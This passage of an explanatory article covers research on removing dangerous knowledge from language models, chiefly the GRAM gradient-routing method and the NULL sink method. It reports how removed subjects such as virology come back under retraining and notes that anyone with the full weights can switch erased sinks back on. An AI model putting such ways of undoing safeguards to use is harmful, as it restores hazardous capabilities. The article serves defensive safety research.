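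A ratio well below 1 can reflect a small difference in error, because models improve slowly late in training. Removing a subject also doesn't bring the ratio to zero, because a model that has never read a virology paper can still predict many of the words in one, since most are ordinary English.

### Deleting a story topic

The first experiment used two million children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, had their own modules, and the other 44 were general text. The models had about 26 million parameters. For the filtering comparison, the researchers trained five models, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one topic each.

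The experiments compared GRAM with three other removal methods. The first adds an adapter for each topic to a frozen model trained only on general text, and the developer leaves out the adapters that a user should not have. The second, maximum-entropy unlearning, starts from the fully trained baseline. The third, an earlier modular design called DEMix, gives general text and each topic separate feed-forward parts of equal size, with no shared part that is always active. The last column of the table shows the result after 75 steps of retraining on 128 text samples from each removed topic.

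| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM scored very close to filtering in every column. Maximum entropy kept general ability but only suppressed knowledge of the topics, which returned almost completely. DEMix had the lowest scores on the removed topics only because it did badly on everything. Weaker general ability also explains some of the adapters' apparent advantage, since their general score was lower too.

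The models' text changed as expected. One story began with a boy called Samuel hearing a strange whirring outside his home. With the module for aliens on, GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien in the yard. Without the module, the story was still coherent, but Samuel saw tiny robots working in the fields instead.

The close match with filtering may partly depend on a small trace of the removed topics in the general weights offsetting a slight general weakness, much as a trace and general damage can cancel in a relearning test. Roland and colleagues varied how often the general weights learned from the chosen topics. When the general weights never learned from them, the ratio for removed topics was 0.69, well below filtering's 0.78, but the ratio for general stories also fell to 0.90. When they always learned from them, the two ratios rose to 0.89 and 0.97, and retraining brought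 the removed topics back to 0.97, almost as high as after maximum-entropy unlearning. The chosen setting of 30% lies between these extremes, so it may produce a little of both errors.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four specialist subjects: papers on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and papers. Without the general papers, a model might have seemed to lose virology when it had only failed to learn what scientific papers look like.

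GRAM and adapters both performed about as well as filtering, whether tested on general text, the subjects they kept or the subjects they removed. They needed the computing of one training run, whereas filtering needed five. The researchers then retrained each model on about half a million tokens of each removed subject, or 1.3% of the original amount, and kept its best result. This retraining reversed most of the effect of maximum-entropy unlearning, but filtering, GRAM and adapters resisted it well.

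Adapters are simpler, and removing them leaves a control model that was never taught the skill, instead of an approximation of one. In a smaller experiment, Roland and colleagues also built GRAM's modules as adapters and trained ordinary groups of neurons the way they had trained adapters. The results depended on whether the module was trained alongside the general weights or after they were fixed, and the module's shape made little difference.

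Training the modules alongside the rest of the model seems to help when a user needs several subjects. With all four GRAM modules on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, even though training on these labelled subjects had never switched on all four together. Combining several adapters, by contrast, made performance worse on every subject. Roland and colleagues don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better. Because each of the four modules can be on or off, one model has 16 possible versions, and matching them with filtering would take 16 training runs.

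### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training text in proportion. They kept virology and removed the other three subjects. GRAM and adapters gave results close to filtering at every size. With all three methods, the removed subjects' compute ratio fell as models grew, in line with Rathi and Radford's results for medicine. The researchers suggest that a small model improves on any subject mostly by getting better at general English, which it can also learn from the remaining text.

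Roland and colleagues note in their blog post that these ratios compare each model with a baseline of its own size, and that in absolute terms the larger models are still better at the removed subjects. A developer worried about what a model can do for a user should therefore not take a falling ratio as a sign that larger models are safer.

The larger models also recovered less of the removed subjects in retraining, but models of every size were retrained on the same amount of text, half a million tokens. That was about a fifth of each subject's original text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest, so some of the difference in recovery was due to the test's design. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

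### When half the labels are missing

Developers rarely have a correct label for every document. Roland and colleagues trained models with 400 million parameters after removing half of the labels at random. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as general text, so the general weights learned the specialist subjects from it. GRAM instead switched on all its modules for unlabelled text and updated every weight.

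After deletion of all four modules, GRAM's ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60, against 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. Its general ratio was 0.96, slightly below filtering's 0.99. The procedure did not prevent the general weights from learning from unlabelled virology papers, so absorption is the likely explanation, as in the earlier work. *Beyond Data Filtering* had found more direct signs of absorption, because unlabelled text on the removed subject mainly changed the weights set aside for that subject.

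This is GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering, but random gaps are the easy case. A real classifier is more likely to miss whole kinds of document, such as forum posts that discuss virology in plain language. A module trained only on labelled papers might then absorb much less. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies a related problem in reinforcement learning, using monitors that consistently overlook certain cases. Its method routes unwanted behaviour into adapters on a frozen model of up to 8 billion parameters, so it concerns a model's behaviour more than its knowledge of a subject.

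### How encapsulated the modules are

A GRAM module is specialised but not sealed off from the rest of the network. In every layer, it works on activations that the general weights helped to compute, and it adds its output to theirs. Features for grammar, chemistry or the structure of a scientific paper can all affect what it does. By Fodor's criteria, it is domain-specific but has little informational encapsulation. Its operation is also not mandatory, since someone outside the network decides whether it runs.

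The general weights depend much less on the module. The researchers multiplied one module's output by a number raised gradually from 0 to 1. The model's performance on the module's subject rose smoothly to about the baseline's level, while performance on general text stayed flat. This independence comes from the third training step. In the story model, when no module was ever on during training on general text, turning one on later lowered the general ratio from 0.98 to 0.87. When a module was always on, the general weights came to rely on it, and the ratio fell to 0.79 after the modules were deleted.

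DEMix separates the parts more completely, so each topic part has to learn basic English from a small share of the stories, and the results were poor even on the topics it kept. A small module can hold a subject because the general weights already provide most of the language ability it needs.

After its virology module is deleted, a network can relearn virology with its remaining weights, whereas someone with pure alexia usually cannot rebuild fast word reading elsewhere in the brain. In the story experiment, retraining raised the ratio for removed topics by about 0.09 in both GRAM and the filtered models, so after deletion, GRAM learned those topics about as well as models that had never read them. Roland and colleagues did not teach the models an unrelated subject, so this is only indirect evidence of their general ability to learn.

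### A removable part for each of six million articles

GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, which would be impractical for a publisher's articles or individual users' data. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, developed a method for that problem at about the same time. Their models, called NULLs, have 500 shared neurons in each layer's feed-forward part and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. A random number generator uses an article's title to choose 100 sinks. When the model reads that article, only those sinks and the shared neurons are active.

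The method also trains the shared neurons, so they could learn a fact that appears in only one article, but every other article changes them too and tends to overwrite it. Each of the article's sinks is active for only one article in 80, so fewer other articles change it. The sinks learn the fact first, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to correct. When a fact appears in many articles, those articles keep reinforcing it in the shared neurons.

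Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about six million Wikipedia articles. To unlearn an article, they switched off its sinks and used those of the most similar article instead. The model lost most facts that only the target article contained and kept those that other articles repeated. Some facts from the target article survived, but a model retrained without the article could also predict them, presumably by inferring them from related knowledge. Gradient ascent and NPO weakened the unique and repeated facts at about the same rate.

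They also ran a relearning test on another model, which had a set of sinks for the Harry Potter books. They turned those sinks off, trained the model on some of the text, and measured how well it predicted the rest. It improved at about the same speed as a model that had never been trained on the books, so C2 was about equal to C1. The same kind of training reversed NPO within 10 steps.

These tests switched sinks off without erasing them, so the knowledge was still in the weights. Switching them off is enough when a company runs the model itself, but anyone who had the full weights could switch the sinks back on. Ghosal and colleagues suggest setting an article's sinks to zero to remove it permanently. Since each article uses 1 in 80 sinks, chosen at random, erasing 80 articles would erase about 63% of all sinks and damage what the model learned from many other articles. Permanent removal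 therefore seems practical for a few large sources but not for thousands of separate requests. A request must also match a source that the developer defined before training.

### Conditions the researchers have not tested

All the main GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text, which is an imperfect guide to what it can help someone do. Rathi and Radford's filtered models also did badly on exam questions, but nobody has run a comparable test of GRAM. Roland and colleagues also leave open how the separation is affected by instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. This training could strengthen the separation or weaken it, for example by teaching the general weights some virology. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will.

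Some subjects may also be too entangled with useful knowledge for any method to separate. If general biology teaches most of what a dangerous task requires, the general weights will learn it from ordinary text, and deleting a small virology module won't remove that knowledge. Cloud and colleagues hope that routing could isolate a narrower ability than filtering can, but they accept that removing one of two entangled abilities may unavoidably harm the other.

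A reader of Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM will still be useful once models can keep learning after release or work out the missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied that it will, because a model that has to read millions of tokens of virology before it can help costs more to misuse, and a company that runs the model can watch for such material in its input. As with filtering, the company can no longer do this monitoring once someone has downloaded the weights and runs the model themselves.
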